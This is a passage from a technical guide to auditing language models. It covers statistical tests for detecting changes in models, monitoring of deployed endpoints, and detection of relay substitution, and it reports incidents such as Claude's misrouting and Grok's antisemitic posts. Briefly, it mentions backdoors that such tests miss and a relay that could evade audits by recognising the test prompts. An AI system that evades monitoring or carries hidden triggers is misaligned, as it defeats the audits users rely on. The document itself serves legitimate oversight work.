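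Exact matching works poorly on long answers because a small sample may contain no two identical ones. Gao and colleagues prefer a Hamming kernel, which counts the positions at which two answers have the same token. It needs fewer samples, but it can miss differences between versions because it depends only on how often each token appears at each position. For example, one version might answer "Yes, safe" and "No, dangerous" equally often, while another answers "Yes, dangerous" and "No, safe" equally often. Both versions use each word equally often at each position, so the MMD is zero even though they never give the same answer.

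With a finite sample, the estimated distance will rarely be exactly zero even if nothing has changed. The auditor can find out how large it gets by chance in two ways:

- In a simulation, the auditor repeatedly draws two samples from the trusted copy and calculates the distance between them.
- In a permutation test, the auditor pools the answers from both sources, shuffles the labels and recalculates the distance many times.

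Either way, the p-value is the share of these distances that are at least as large as the observed one. Permutation may reduce the test's power, but it needs no further samples from the reference. It may be the only option for an auditor whose reference is last March's version of a commercial model, since that version may no longer be available.

#### How well the test works

Gao and colleagues tested the method on five open models with 25 prompts from Wikipedia in five languages. With ten 50-token answers per prompt from each source, the median power against quantised and watermarked versions was 77.4%. Power was much lower when the only change was from 32-bit to 16-bit weights, probably a change few users would notice.

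The test also detected fine-tuning more than half the time after only 42 training steps. It did so even when the model was fine-tuned on code and the test prompts came from Wikipedia, so a test can sometimes detect an update aimed at a different task.

Later results were less encouraging. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) reports that power on smaller models stayed below 20% and was usually close to 5%, the rate at which the test would flag an unchanged model. It also reports large distances between instances of the same model, even from a reputable provider. An auditor who estimates chance variation from a single local copy may therefore mistake ordinary differences between servers for a change of model.

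An auditor with more access to the reference model can use its probabilities as well as its text. *DiFR* (2025) describes a rank-based test that draws one answer from the endpoint and typically 100 from a local copy of that model, then ranks the endpoint's answer among the local ones by its probability under the local model. If the two models are the same, every rank is equally likely.

#### The audit of Llama endpoints

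In the summer of 2024, Gao and colleagues tested 31 commercial endpoints that served four of Meta's Llama models. An endpoint failed only if its outputs differed significantly from those of both the 32-bit and the 16-bit weights. Eleven endpoints failed, including all of Perplexity's. On one model, Perplexity's answers were about as far from Meta's reference as those of a different model, GPT-3.5 Turbo. Each audit cost less than a dollar.

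These failures are good evidence that the output differed, but they do not show why it differed or whether it was worse. Perplexity's answers seemed less varied than the reference answers, which could be due to its sampling settings or to altered weights. On a coding task, differences in MMD explained only about 39% of the variation in accuracy differences between pairs of sources.

Differences in the prompts could also have confounded the audit. The default template for Llama 3.1 inserts the current date, but token counts showed that the providers were not including the date, so Gao and colleagues removed it from their local copy. They disclose that Liang is a co-founder of Together AI, whose endpoints passed every test, and say that no audited provider saw the results before publication.

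### Testing by betting

Richter and colleagues start from a behaviour the auditor cares about, such as toxicity, and compare the distributions of its scores. Their hypotheses are

H₀: D(P, P′) ≤ ε

H₁: D(P, P′) > ε

where P and P′ are the behaviour distributions of the old and new versions, D is a distance between them and ε is the largest change the auditor will tolerate. An exact test sets ε to zero.

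The method belongs to a branch of statistics that Ramdas, Grünwald and colleagues (2022) review in *Game-Theoretic Statistics and Safe Anytime-Valid Inference*. It treats evidence against the null hypothesis as the winnings of an imaginary gambler who bets that the versions differ. The gambler starts with a wealth W of 1, and a small neural network φ sets the stakes:

1. Both versions answer the same prompt, and the scorer gives their answers the scores b and b′.
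2. The software multiplies the wealth by [1 + φ(b) − φ(b′)] / e^ε.
3. If the wealth has reached 1/α, the auditor rejects the null hypothesis. At the 5% level, this threshold is 20.
4. Otherwise the software trains φ on all the scores so far, and the auditor sends the next prompt.

The network must set each bet before it receives the new scores, because bets chosen afterwards would win on noise alone. Its outputs must lie between −q and q, for some q below ½, so that the wealth can never fall below zero. The distance D is the largest average value of φ(b) − φ(b′) that any network in the same family can achieve.

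In the earlier example, 10% of prompts switched to refusal and 3% switched away. With ε at zero, the best bet multiplies wealth by 1.54 when only the new version refuses, by 0.46 when only the old one does, and by 1 when they agree. Wealth is about 7 after 100 typical prompts and reaches 20 after about 150. A real test would take longer because φ has to learn the stakes. If the two kinds of switch were equally common, the average multiplier would be 1, so the gambler would have no advantage.

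#### Why the auditor can stop at any time

When the true distance is no more than ε, the expected multiplier is at most (1 + ε)/e^ε, which never exceeds 1. The gambler's expected wealth therefore never rises above its starting value. Ville's inequality (1939) then limits the chance of a false alarm over the whole test, however long it runs:

P(wealth ever reaches 1/α) ≤ α

To see why, suppose more than 5% of tests on unchanged models eventually reached a wealth of 20. A gambler who always quit at 20 would end with more than 0.05 × 20 = 1 on average. That is impossible, because no rule for quitting can turn a fair or losing game into a winning one.

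The auditor can therefore look at the result after every prompt and stop as soon as the wealth reaches 20. With an ordinary test, repeated checking raises the false-positive rate. If an auditor runs a z-test at the 5% level after each of ten equal batches and stops at the first significant result, the rate is about 19%.

Ville's inequality allows an auditor to stop the test at any point, but *Two ways game-theoretic probability can improve data analysis* (2023) notes that it does not by itself permit changes to the later experiment. Training φ between prompts is still allowed because the training procedure is part of the original plan. Allowing early stopping also reduces the test's power somewhat when the test has a fixed maximum length. *The Exact Ville Identity with Applications to E-Values* (2026) shows that an auditor who commits to such a limit can use a threshold below 1/α.

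#### The experiments

Richter and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3 8B, Gemma 7B and Mistral 7B on harmful answers to remove their safety training, and saved ten altered checkpoints of each. They compared every checkpoint with its original on prompts that tend to draw out toxic text. Even for the checkpoints closest to the original, the exact test detected the change in almost 80% of runs of up to 2,000 prompts. The test needed fewer prompts for more heavily altered checkpoints, often only a few hundred. Since the fine-tuning was meant to make the models harmful, an ordinary update might be harder to detect.

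Comparing each original model with itself, using different random seeds to generate the text, gave a false-positive rate below 5% for all three models. But each rate comes from only 24 runs, and even zero false positives in 24 runs would be compatible with a true rate of up to about 12%. In a similar check on the altered Llama checkpoints, nine had no false positives and one had two in 24 runs (8%). The mathematical guarantee is stronger evidence than these small samples that false positives are rare.

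The same applies to their comparison with a Kolmogorov-Smirnov test, a standard test for differences between two distributions, repeated after every batch. It gave two false alarms in 24 runs for two of the models and none for the third. The betting test gave one false alarm for one model and none for the other two. The difference is in the expected direction but could easily be chance.

### How the tolerance changes the result

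Suppose the versions differ enough for wealth to grow by 3% per prompt on average when ε is zero. Dividing by e^ε slows this growth, and the typical number of prompts needed to reach 20 is

n = ln 20 / (ln 1.03 − ε)

| Tolerance ε | Prompts needed |
|---|---|
| 0 | 102 |
| 0.02 | 314 |
| 0.025 | 658 |
| 0.03 | wealth does not grow |

With a tolerance of 0.02, the auditor needs three times as many prompts to detect the change. With a tolerance of 0.03, the wealth shrinks slightly on average, so the test does not flag the change however many prompts the auditor sends.

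The actual tolerance can be much larger than ε. In the refusal example, the refusal rate rises by 7 points, so D is almost 0.07 if φ can range from nearly −½ to ½. But the best possible bet increases wealth by only about 2% per prompt, because wealth grows with the average logarithm of the multipliers, which is smaller than the average gain. A tolerance of 0.02 is therefore enough to stop wealth growing, and an auditor who chose it to detect any distance above 0.02 would probably miss one of 0.07. The guarantee against false alarms still holds. But Richter and colleagues' proof that the test eventually detects a change assumes that wealth grows fast enough, and a distance above ε does not ensure that.

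#### Who sets the tolerance

A distance of 0.02 between neural-network outputs means little to a regulator, so Richter and colleagues suggest basing the test's tolerance, ε, on a familiar change. In one test, they measured how far Llama 3's toxicity scores moved when they altered its sampling settings, and set ε to that distance, 0.0038. They then fine-tuned the model on five sets of unrelated tasks. All five versions became more toxic, and the test flagged all of them. The most toxic version, trained on tasks such as describing code and detecting stereotypes, was further from the original than a model deliberately made less likely to refuse.

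For translation, the researchers set the tolerance to the distance between the model's scores with and without worked examples in the prompt. For the 8-billion-parameter Llama model, this was 0.0072, and the test almost always detected a switch to a better translation model within 100 samples. For the 70-billion-parameter model, the same rule gave 0.0604. Switching from that model to another translation model raised the average quality score by more than half, from 0.079 to 0.123, but the test did not detect the change in any of ten runs of up to 600 samples. A reasonable-sounding rule can therefore produce a strict test for one model and a very loose one for another.

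The distance is also hard to measure. Richter and colleagues found that their estimates for heavily altered checkpoints kept rising as they added data, and had not levelled off when they ran out of prompts. In two of their tolerance settings, the test flagged a model in 3 of 24 runs although its estimated distance was within ε. That could be chance, or the true distance could have been larger than the estimate.

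A developer benefits from a generous tolerance, so it would be better for whoever would have to deal with the consequences of a missed change, such as a regulator or hospital, to state the largest acceptable change in ordinary units before seeing any results. The auditor can then use simulation to check that the test detects changes above that size. The choice of baseline also matters, because if each of ten releases may differ from the previous one by 2 points, the last can be 20 points from the version that passed the original safety review.

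### Showing that a change is small

A non-significant result does not show that behaviour stayed the same, because a test with few prompts will miss all but the largest changes. Even when the null hypothesis includes a tolerance, wealth that never reaches 20 may mean either that the change is within the tolerance or that the test was too short.

*Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) uses a betting test to detect endpoints that secretly send 30% of queries to a substitute model. The test needed about 28 queries on average when the substitute was a different size of the same model family, and about 68 when it was a distinct model. When the substitute differed only in temperature, the test flagged less than 1% of runs within 200 queries. The paper sensibly treats a run that never reaches the threshold as indeterminate, not as a pass.

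To support a claim of no material change, an auditor needs an equivalence test. Its null hypothesis is that the versions differ by at least a margin m in either direction, so the auditor needs evidence that they are similar. The usual procedure is two one-sided tests (TOST), one to reject a fall of m or more and one to reject a rise of m or more. If both tests reject at the 5% level, the auditor can conclude that the change is smaller than m. This is the same as checking that the 90% confidence interval for the change lies entirely between −m and m.

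Suppose two versions of a model are given the same 400 independent prompts. The newer version refuses 22 that the older one answered, and answers 18 that the older one refused, so the refusal rate rises by 1 percentage point. McNemar's test gives a z of only 0.6. The 90% interval for the change runs from −1.6 to 3.6 points, so we can claim that the refusal rate changed by less than 5 points, but not that it changed by less than 3.

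The number of prompts needed depends on how often the versions disagree. If the true difference is zero and the versions disagree on a share d of prompts, an equivalence test with 80% power needs

n = [(1.645 + 1.282) × √d / m]²

If the two versions disagree on 10% of prompts, this formula requires about 2,140 prompts for a margin of 2 points and four times as many for a margin of 1 point. Singh's published sample sizes are smaller because his formula uses 0.842 instead of 1.282. With 0.842, each one-sided test has 80% power, but both tests have to succeed, which happens only about 60% of the time.

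Singh also examined 16 public claims that a compressed model was equivalent to its original. None came with a numerical margin stated in advance, or with the per-question results needed to check the claim. He says readers cannot tell whether the claims are true, but he does not say that any of them is false.

Researchers who do state a margin justify it in different ways:

- *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) chose 5 points because the groups of models it compared differed by 30 to 48 points, and also reported results for 3 and 7.
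- *The Blindness of Document-Level Translation Evaluation* (2026) chose 3 points on a 100-point scale, which is less than the typical disagreement between human raters.
- *NOLLI* (2026), a puzzle benchmark in English and Korean, used 10 points to match the width of its difficulty bands. Four models differed significantly between the languages, but by less than 5 points, so they still counted as equivalent.

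A margin of 10 points may be reasonable for puzzles but would be far too wide for how often a model refuses requests for help with weapons. Two versions can also have equivalent averages even when many individual answers have changed, so Singh recommends reporting the number of changed answers alongside the net difference.

### Testing many behaviours at once

An auditor who tests 50 unchanged behaviours at the 5% level should expect 50 × 0.05 = 2.5 false alarms. If the tests are independent, the chance of at least one is 92%. There are several common corrections:

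- The Bonferroni correction divides the significance level by the number of tests, so each behaviour needs a p-value below 0.001. This keeps the chance of even one false alarm at 5% or less.
- Holm's method gives the same protection with slightly more power. It compares the smallest p-value with 0.05/50, the next with 0.05/49 and so on, and stops at the first failure.
- The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure controls the false discovery rate, the expected share of flagged behaviours that did not really change. It sorts the p-values, finds the largest rank k whose p-value is at most k × 0.05/50, and flags the first k behaviours.

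Suppose the five smallest of 50 p-values are 0.0002, 0.0008, 0.0027, 0.0036 and 0.012, and the rest are above 0.05. Without correction, the auditor flags all five. Benjamini-Hochberg flags four, and Bonferroni and Holm flag two.

The stricter methods make real changes easier to miss. With 50 tests, the Bonferroni correction raises the smallest shift detectable with 80% power from 2.8 standard errors to 4.1. If the standard error is 1.8 points, the smallest detectable shift rises from 5 points to 7.4. Auditors can limit this loss of power by naming a few critical behaviours in advance and testing them separately from the rest.

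The Benjamini-Hochberg guarantee can fail when tests depend on each other in certain ways, and behaviours such as refusal and response length are often related. A version called eBH, which uses betting tests, keeps the guarantee under any dependence. With 50 behaviours and a target false discovery rate of 0.05, the auditor runs a betting test for each behaviour and finds the largest k for which the k highest final wealths are all at least 50/(0.05k). The auditor then flags those k behaviours. A behaviour flagged alone needs a final wealth of 1,000, but if ten are flagged together, each needs only 100.

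Corrections are even more important when software searches for changes that nobody specified in advance. *Reliable Behavior Discovery via False Discovery Rate Control* (Madras, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested methods in which a language model proposes patterns in another model's behaviour. Without correction, between 40% and 95% of the reported patterns were false. Using half the queries to find patterns and the other half to test them with eBH lowered the rate to around the 10% target, but also reduced true discoveries by 36% on average.

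*Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models* (2026) applies the same separation to a pair of models. A language model reads pairs of answers, typically 20, and proposes a difference. A blinded test then checks the difference on new pairs, with a Benjamini-Hochberg correction across all the proposals. Testing on the original pairs would be circular, because the language model used them to propose the difference.

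### What the prompts and scores leave out

Every result applies only to the prompts and the score that the auditor chose. Richter and colleagues found that adding random noise to the toxicity scores slowed detection but did not reduce the eventual detection rate. A score that measures something other than the intended behaviour is a greater danger than a noisy one. If a toxicity classifier gives higher scores to text that contains swearing, a version that swears more in harmless jokes will seem to have become more toxic.

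Model Equality Testing avoids this problem because it needs no behaviour score, but it doesn't distinguish a harmless change of phrasing from a loss of safety. An auditor could use it as a first screen and then test specific behaviours on any version it flags. A version that passes could still have changed in a behaviour that the prompts rarely elicit.

Neither kind of test is suited to detecting very rare behaviour. Richter and colleagues warn that their test is not designed to find backdoors, in which a model behaves normally until a particular trigger appears in the prompt. If a new version misbehaves on one request in 10,000, a random sample of 400 prompts has only a 4% chance of including such a request.

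## Monitoring models that are already deployed

An auditor who compares two versions usually knows when one replaced the other. But providers also change deployed models without announcing it, so users don't know which date to test around. Detecting these changes requires repeated measurements, using a test that is cheap enough to run every day or every hour and doesn't raise a false alarm whenever the servers are busy.

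### Changes without a new version name

Some of Claude Sonnet 4's answers got worse in August and early September 2025, although the model's name did not change. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) attributes this to three faults in the systems that run the company's models. From 5 August, a routing error sent about 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests to servers configured for much longer inputs. A routine load-balancing change later increased this share, which peaked at 16% during one hour on 31 August. A second fault occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into answers to English questions, and a third sometimes excluded the most probable next token from selection.

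Anthropic says its evaluations missed the problem, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. The early fault was also too rare for an ordinary benchmark to detect. Even if every misrouted request had failed, the average score would have fallen by only 0.8 points. Miller calculated that detecting a 3-point difference would take 969 questions. On the same assumptions, detecting a 0.8-point difference would take about 13,600. But some users were affected much more than the average, because a user who reached a wrong server was likely to stay on it. About 30% of the people who used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, during the fault had at least one message misrouted.

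Changes to a model's instructions can have more dramatic effects. Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, had three such incidents on the social network X in 2025. xAI blamed those in February and May on unauthorised changes to the system prompt, according to The Decoder's *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses* (2025). In July, Grok praised Hitler. KOST 103.5's *Musk's Grok AI Chatbot Issues Apology For Antisemitic Posts* (2025) quotes the apology, in which xAI blamed a code update that was "independent of the underlying language model" and active for 16 hours. The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI company xAI apologizes "deeply" for Grok's "horrific behavior"* reports that the update had let an outdated instruction into the system prompt.

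Outsiders could not have identified that cause from timing alone. Before xAI gave its explanation, Czopek (2025), in *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?*, reported that the company had also changed Grok's published instructions over the preceding weekend, telling it not to shy away from politically incorrect claims. Outsiders therefore knew of one plausible cause but could not see the other.

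In April 2026, Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* described three more changes, this time in the software around the model:

- On 4 March, Anthropic lowered the default reasoning effort in Claude Code from high to medium. A message in the product explained this, so the change was not secret, but most users kept the new default.
- On 26 March, an update that should have deleted old reasoning once from sessions left idle for over an hour began deleting it at every turn. Claude became forgetful and repetitive.
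- On 16 April, Anthropic added an instruction to the system prompt that limited the length of answers.

InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026) reports that the weights stayed the same. Users still noticed a large difference. Fortune (2026) reports that several power users said they had cancelled their subscriptions, and that an AI executive at AMD called Claude Code unusable for complex engineering.

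The length instruction shipped on the same day as a new model, Claude Opus 4.7, so comparing Claude Code before and after that date would not have separated the effect of the prompt from that of the model. Anthropic separated the two by removing lines from the prompt and running a broader set of evaluations. In one evaluation, the instruction caused a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, so the new model could not be responsible for that loss. Few outsiders could run this experiment, and they have to rely on the companies' statements that the weights did not change. In other cases the model itself changed, as with the GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew in April 2025.

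### Why an unchanged model gives varying answers

A monitor has to distinguish such changes from the ordinary variation of one model on one service. Setting the temperature to zero removes the deliberate randomness in word choice, but the model's probabilities still fluctuate. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) cites work by Horace He and Thinking Machines Lab that traces much of this fluctuation to batching. A server processes many users' requests together, and the size of each batch depends on how busy the server is.

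Batch size can affect a model's answer because computers round the result of each addition. In standard computer arithmetic, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) gives 0.6. A different batch size can change the order in which the server adds numbers, which slightly alters the probabilities of the words the model might write next. If two words are almost equally likely, this can change which one the model writes, and the rest of the answer may then differ. Successive requests may also reach different types of hardware.

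These fluctuations can cause false alarms even in a statistically correct test. Suppose an auditor collects the first sample on a quiet night and the second on a busy afternoon. The two distributions may really differ even though the provider has changed nothing, and a sensitive enough test will detect the difference.

### Log-probability tracking

Some endpoints return log-probabilities, the natural logarithms of the probabilities that the model gives to the likeliest next tokens. These contain much more information than the one token that the model writes. Chauvin and colleagues send the single letter "x", ask for one token of output and record the log-probabilities. After repeating this many times, they compare two periods with the statistic

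S = average over tokens of |mean log-probability in period 1 − mean log-probability in period 2|

Suppose three tokens have mean log-probabilities of −0.2, −2.0 and −4.0 in the first period and −0.3, −1.7 and −4.8 in the second. The absolute differences are 0.1, 0.3 and 0.8, so S, their mean, is 0.4.

To test the method, Chauvin and colleagues made 290 altered copies of five open models by fine-tuning them, deleting weights or adding noise. They measured performance by AUC, the probability that an altered copy is further from the original than the original is from itself in a repeat test. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing.

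| Method | Average AUC | Cost of hourly tests for a year |
|---|---|---|
| Model Equality Testing | 0.670 | $146 |
| 100 algebra questions | 0.878 | $332 |
| Log-probability tracking | 0.915 | $0.14 |

The confidence intervals for the last two methods overlap, so log-probability tracking's clear advantage over the algebra questions is its lower cost. Log-probability tracking was much more sensitive to some kinds of change. It reliably detected when about a thousandth of a model's weights had been deleted, while Model Equality Testing needed half to be deleted. It could also detect a single step of ordinary fine-tuning. Every method struggled to detect low-rank adaptation (LoRA), probably because it changes the weights so little. In one small model, the first LoRA step changed them about 1/3,000 as much as a step of ordinary fine-tuning.

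#### The alarm rule

Chauvin and colleagues then monitored 189 commercial endpoints for over four months. Every hour, they compared two adjacent windows of 24 responses. They reported a change only if S was above 1.0 and at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average for that endpoint. An S of 1.0 means the probabilities of the returned tokens changed by a factor of about 2.7 on average.

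They chose this rule because they could not check which alarms were real and because some endpoints were much noisier than others. The number of tests alone would justify a strict threshold. Chauvin and colleagues did not follow every endpoint for the whole period, but their observations add up to 42.8 years, or about 375,000 hourly tests. At the 5% level, an auditor would expect about 19,000 false alarms. Many would come in runs, because successive windows share most of their data. But even one separate comparison every two days would produce about 7,800 tests and 390 false alarms, ten times the number of changes that Chauvin and colleagues reported.

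Anytime-valid tests limit the false alarms from checking one endpoint repeatedly, but an auditor would still have to correct for testing 189 endpoints. The tests would also flag an endpoint whose serving noise changed from week to week.

The strict rule makes small changes hard to detect. Suppose the test distinguishes an altered model from the original with an AUC of 0.9, and the distances follow normal distributions with the same spread whether or not the model has changed. A single comparison would detect the change 57% of the time if the auditor accepted a 5% false-alarm rate, but only 3% of the time if the auditor allowed one false alarm in 10,000. The laboratory result for a single step of fine-tuning therefore doesn't apply to the field trial, which probably recorded only large changes.

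The trial found 37 suspected changes on 29 endpoints, 34 of them affecting models with openly available weights. No provider confirmed any of these changes. Chauvin and colleagues had asked four providers about earlier suspected changes. xAI and Fireworks did not reply, and Lambda and Nebius said they could not share details, though Nebius added that it makes changes regularly.

Comparing adjacent windows can also miss gradual changes and faults that affect only some requests. If a provider moves traffic to a new model over several weeks, each day looks much like the one before. If a fault affects only some requests, the normal responses dilute its effect on the average. At Claude's peak misrouting rate of 16%, about four of 24 responses would come from the wrong servers. S would reach 1.0 only if the mean log-probabilities for the two kinds of server differed by more than 6, so this rule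 would probably have missed the fault.

Many endpoints do not allow the method. On OpenRouter, a gateway to models from more than 60 providers, only 23% of the endpoints that responded returned log-probabilities. In September 2025, OpenAI also began rejecting OpenRouter requests to its GPT-4.1 models for fewer than 16 output tokens, though its own service still accepted them.

### Border inputs

In *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026) get similar sensitivity from text alone by using border inputs. These are prompts that leave two or more tokens almost exactly tied as the most likely first token of the answer. At low temperature, a tiny change in the model breaks the tie, and the model then outputs the same token nearly every time.

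A model gives each token a score called a logit. If only two tokens matter and the first leads by a gap g, the model picks it with probability

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−g/T))

where T is the temperature. Suppose an update increases the gap by 0.01. The table shows how often the model picks the first token before and after the update:

| Temperature | Tied tokens (g from 0 to 0.01) | Clear favourite (g from 2 to 2.01) |
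|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50.0% to 50.2% | 88.1% to 88.2% |
| 0.1 | 50.0% to 52.5% | over 99.9% both times |
| 0.01 | 50.0% to 73.1% | over 99.9% both times |
| 0.001 | 50.0% to over 99.9% | over 99.9% both times |

Chauvin and colleagues prove a general form of this result. For two tokens and a small change δ in the gap, the signal-to-noise ratio of one answer is given by

SNR² = p(1 − p)δ² / T²

With an exact tie, p(1 − p) stays at ¼, so the ratio grows without limit as T approaches zero. With a clear favourite, p(1 − p) shrinks exponentially, faster than 1/T² grows, so the ratio falls to zero. At very low temperature, border inputs are therefore extremely sensitive, and prompts chosen at random are nearly useless.

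Two logits would almost never be equal in exact arithmetic, but real systems store them with limited precision, which rounds close values to the same number. Fluctuations in serving can also change which of two nearly equal logits is higher. This noise helps create the prompts that this monitor uses, although it hampers other monitors.

To find border inputs, Chauvin and colleagues send many very short prompts three times each at the lowest available temperature and keep those that produce more than one answer. When two answers are equally likely, three tries produce both 75% of the time. For most of the commercial endpoints they searched, they needed fewer than 1,500 requests to find a border input. Border inputs are specific to a model, so an auditor may need to search for new ones after the model changes.

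In laboratory tests, five border inputs with three answers each gave an AUC of 0.9. At GPT-4.1 prices, hourly checks would cost $2.20 a year. The best earlier text-only method reached an AUC of 0.88 and would cost $67 a year, about thirty times as much.

The field evidence is more limited. Chauvin and colleagues searched 131 endpoints and found border inputs on 73 to 78% of them, depending on how much they spent on the search. But they monitored only 53 endpoints, from an earlier set, once a day for 23 days. If each of the five prompts had two equally likely answers, the three responses to every prompt would agree by chance on about one day in a thousand, which would look like a change. To guard against this, they counted a change only if the distance from the reference answers stayed low for at least four days and then high for at least four. An incident as short as Grok's 16-hour one in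 July would not be counted.

The second trial detected eight changes in 53 endpoints over 23 days, or about 2.4 per endpoint per year, compared with 0.86 in the log-probability trial. One of the eight matched a public notice from the provider Together AI, which had redirected requests for a Mistral model with 7 billion parameters to a different model with 14 billion. The difference in rates is little evidence of which method is better, because the second trial concentrated on cheap endpoints and used a different alarm rule.

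### Stability Monitor

A third approach uses the same ordinary prompts for every endpoint. Leshin, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity*, describe Stability Monitor, a service that sends each endpoint 800 short requests every few hours. It converts each answer into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents the text, and compares the new answers with a baseline by their energy distance:

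E = 2 × (average distance between old and new answers) − (average distance among old answers) − (average distance among new answers)

This works much like the maximum mean discrepancy in Model Equality Testing. In the simplest case, a refusal counts as 1 and any other answer as 0. If the refusal rate rises from 10% to 30%, the three averages are 0.34, 0.18 and 0.42, so E is 2 × 0.34 − 0.18 − 0.42 = 0.08.

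The service adds up the distances for all prompts and calculates a p-value with a permutation test. It then combines the p-values over time with an anytime-valid method. When the evidence passes a threshold, the service records a change and makes the latest answers the new baseline. Comparing answers with a fixed baseline, unlike comparing adjacent windows, lets evidence of a gradual change build up. But if the baseline sample is unusual by chance, every later comparison shares the same error.

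Leshin and colleagues tested the service by altering models on their own server. It detected changes of model family, version, serving software and numerical precision at the next measurement. It needed 18 measurements, or 14,400 requests, to detect a drop in temperature from 0.7 to 0.6. The researchers observed no false alarms before or after these changes, but they took only a few measurements before each one. Most of the researchers work for Project VAIL, which runs the service, so independent tests would be useful.

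Commercial endpoints differed widely. For one version of Kimi K2, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot, nearly every measurement of the provider DeepInfra in November 2025 triggered an alarm, while Moonshot's own endpoint triggered none. The alarms may reflect lasting instability from spreading requests over a varying mix of hardware or software, since DeepInfra is unlikely to have replaced the model several times a day. In December, the provider Parasail confirmed that one alarm coincided with a hardware switch after a machine failed.

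### Testing relay services

Many customers reach models through a relay, a reseller that passes requests on to the companies that run the models. A dishonest relay can charge for an expensive model and serve a cheap one. *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (Miao, Huang and colleagues, October 2026) describes a test for this that needs only 250 requests.

The test uses five simple prompts that ask the model to choose from a fixed set, such as letters, numbers or colours. When language models choose "at random", they favour particular options, and different models have different favourites. The auditor collects 1,000 answers to each prompt from a trusted endpoint and 50 from the relay. A chi-squared test, which compares how often each option appears, gives one p-value per prompt, and the Cauchy combination test merges the five:

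T = average of tan[π(½ − p)]

combined p-value = ½ − arctan(T)/π

This lets one informative prompt determine the result. If the five p-values are 0.001, 0.4, 0.5, 0.6 and 0.8, the first contributes about 318 to the sum and the others almost nothing. The combined p-value is 0.005, although the other four prompts show no significant difference.

Miao and colleagues tested all 240 pairings of a claimed model with a substitute among 16 models. Even the pair that was hardest to tell apart gave an average p-value of about 0.005. For the four claimed models they examined in more detail, over 99.5% of decisions were correct. This figure averages over 15 substitutes and only one honest endpoint, so the false-positive rate could be as high as 8%. An audit of these four cost between $0.003 and $0.048, plus up to $0.96 to collect the trusted answers, which the auditor can reuse.

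The test assumes that the relay treats the auditor like any other customer. A relay that recognised the five prompts could send them to the genuine model. Miao and colleagues also found that, for some models, even minor configuration changes caused the test to reject the genuine model.

After a rejection, the auditor can compare the relay's answers with stored answers from other models and pick the best match, or estimate what share of requests went to a substitute. In simulations, this usually identified the right model. But under the assumption that the relay replaced the model completely, the software always returns one of the stored models, even if the relay only added a system prompt.

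### From an alarm to a cause

The most sensitive detectors show that an endpoint's output changed, but not what changed or whether a user would care. In one of the log-probability alarms, the text of the tokens changed but their probabilities did not. Chauvin and colleagues think this was probably a superficial change to the tokenizer. A single step of fine-tuning on one conversation would also rarely make a noticeable difference.

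Customers complained about Claude Code for weeks in 2026, but Anthropic says the API was unaffected, so a monitor that queried the API directly would have found nothing. Anyone who depends on a finished product has to test the product itself, with tasks long enough for a fault such as lost reasoning to appear.

Running a full set of behaviour tests all the time is expensive. Chauvin and colleagues mention one project that tested five models four times a day and stopped after 40 days because it cost $5 a day. They suggest running a cheap detector continuously and starting a larger investigation when it raises an alarm. By then, the auditor may no longer be able to query the old version, so they need to save that version's answers to tests of the behaviours that matter, such as refusals or code quality, while the endpoint is still stable.

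Checking the same model at other providers can narrow down the cause of a change. If an open model changes at only one provider, that provider's servers, settings or choice of weights are probably responsible. The comparison is less conclusive when the model changes at several providers together. Border inputs, for example, revealed changes in the same DeepSeek model at two providers. Chauvin and colleagues suggest that both may have replaced it with a newer version, as Together AI had announced for its own service, but only the providers could confirm this.

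## Breaks in the trend across many releases

Claims that AI progress sped up in 2024 compare releases from many developers over several years, whereas a monitor follows one endpoint. These are claims of a structural break, here a change in the slope of a trend. A short series, a break date chosen by searching the data, or a selective set of models can mislead the analyst. The best-known claims concern capability scores, but the same problems would affect a trend in refusals or flattery.

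### Epoch's analysis of its Capabilities Index

Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, combines scores from more than 50 benchmarks into the Epoch Capabilities Index. The scale is arbitrary, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet set at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports that the best score grew about 90% faster after April 2024 than before.

The analysis covers 149 models released between December 2021 and December 2025. Epoch kept only the models that beat every earlier one, which left 17, and fitted a line with one bend:

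score = a + b × t + c × max(0, t − T)

Here t is the release date and T is the date of the bend. The slope is b before the bend and b + c after it. The two segments must meet at T, unlike the separate lines in a Chow test, so the model allows a change in slope but not a jump. Epoch tried 5,000 dates for T, leaving out both ends of the series, and kept the one with the smallest residual sum of squares, which was 8 April 2024. The slope was 8.3 points a year before that date and 15.5 after it.

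Epoch compared the bent line with a straight one using AIC and BIC, two scores that penalise extra parameters. The bent line scored better on both (43.6 against 48.8 on AIC, 47.0 against 50.4 on BIC, where lower is better). This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because in a search like this over 17 points from a straight trend, a bent line would get the better AIC score roughly a quarter of the time.

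The published AIC values also allow a rough significance test. They imply that adding the bend reduces the residual sum of squares by about 42%. If the date of the bend had been fixed in advance, the F statistic would be about 10, against a critical value of 4.6. After an approximate correction for searching over dates, the p-value is about 0.04. This test assumes independent, normal errors, which a series made up only of record-setting scores is unlikely to have.

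Epoch also resampled the 17 points with replacement 2,000 times. The bent line had the better AIC in 90% of the samples and the better BIC in about 80%. These percentages don't measure the risk of a false positive, because samples from a series that bends will usually bend too, even if the original bend arose by chance. Hansen's bootstrap avoids this problem by generating artificial series without a break.

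A second bootstrap resampled the models and picked out the record-setters afresh each time. It gave these 90% intervals:

| Quantity | Estimate | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Slope before the bend, points a year | 8.3 | 6 to 11 |
| Slope after the bend, points a year | 15.5 | 13 to 18 |
| Later slope divided by earlier slope | 1.85 | 1.3 to 3.1 |
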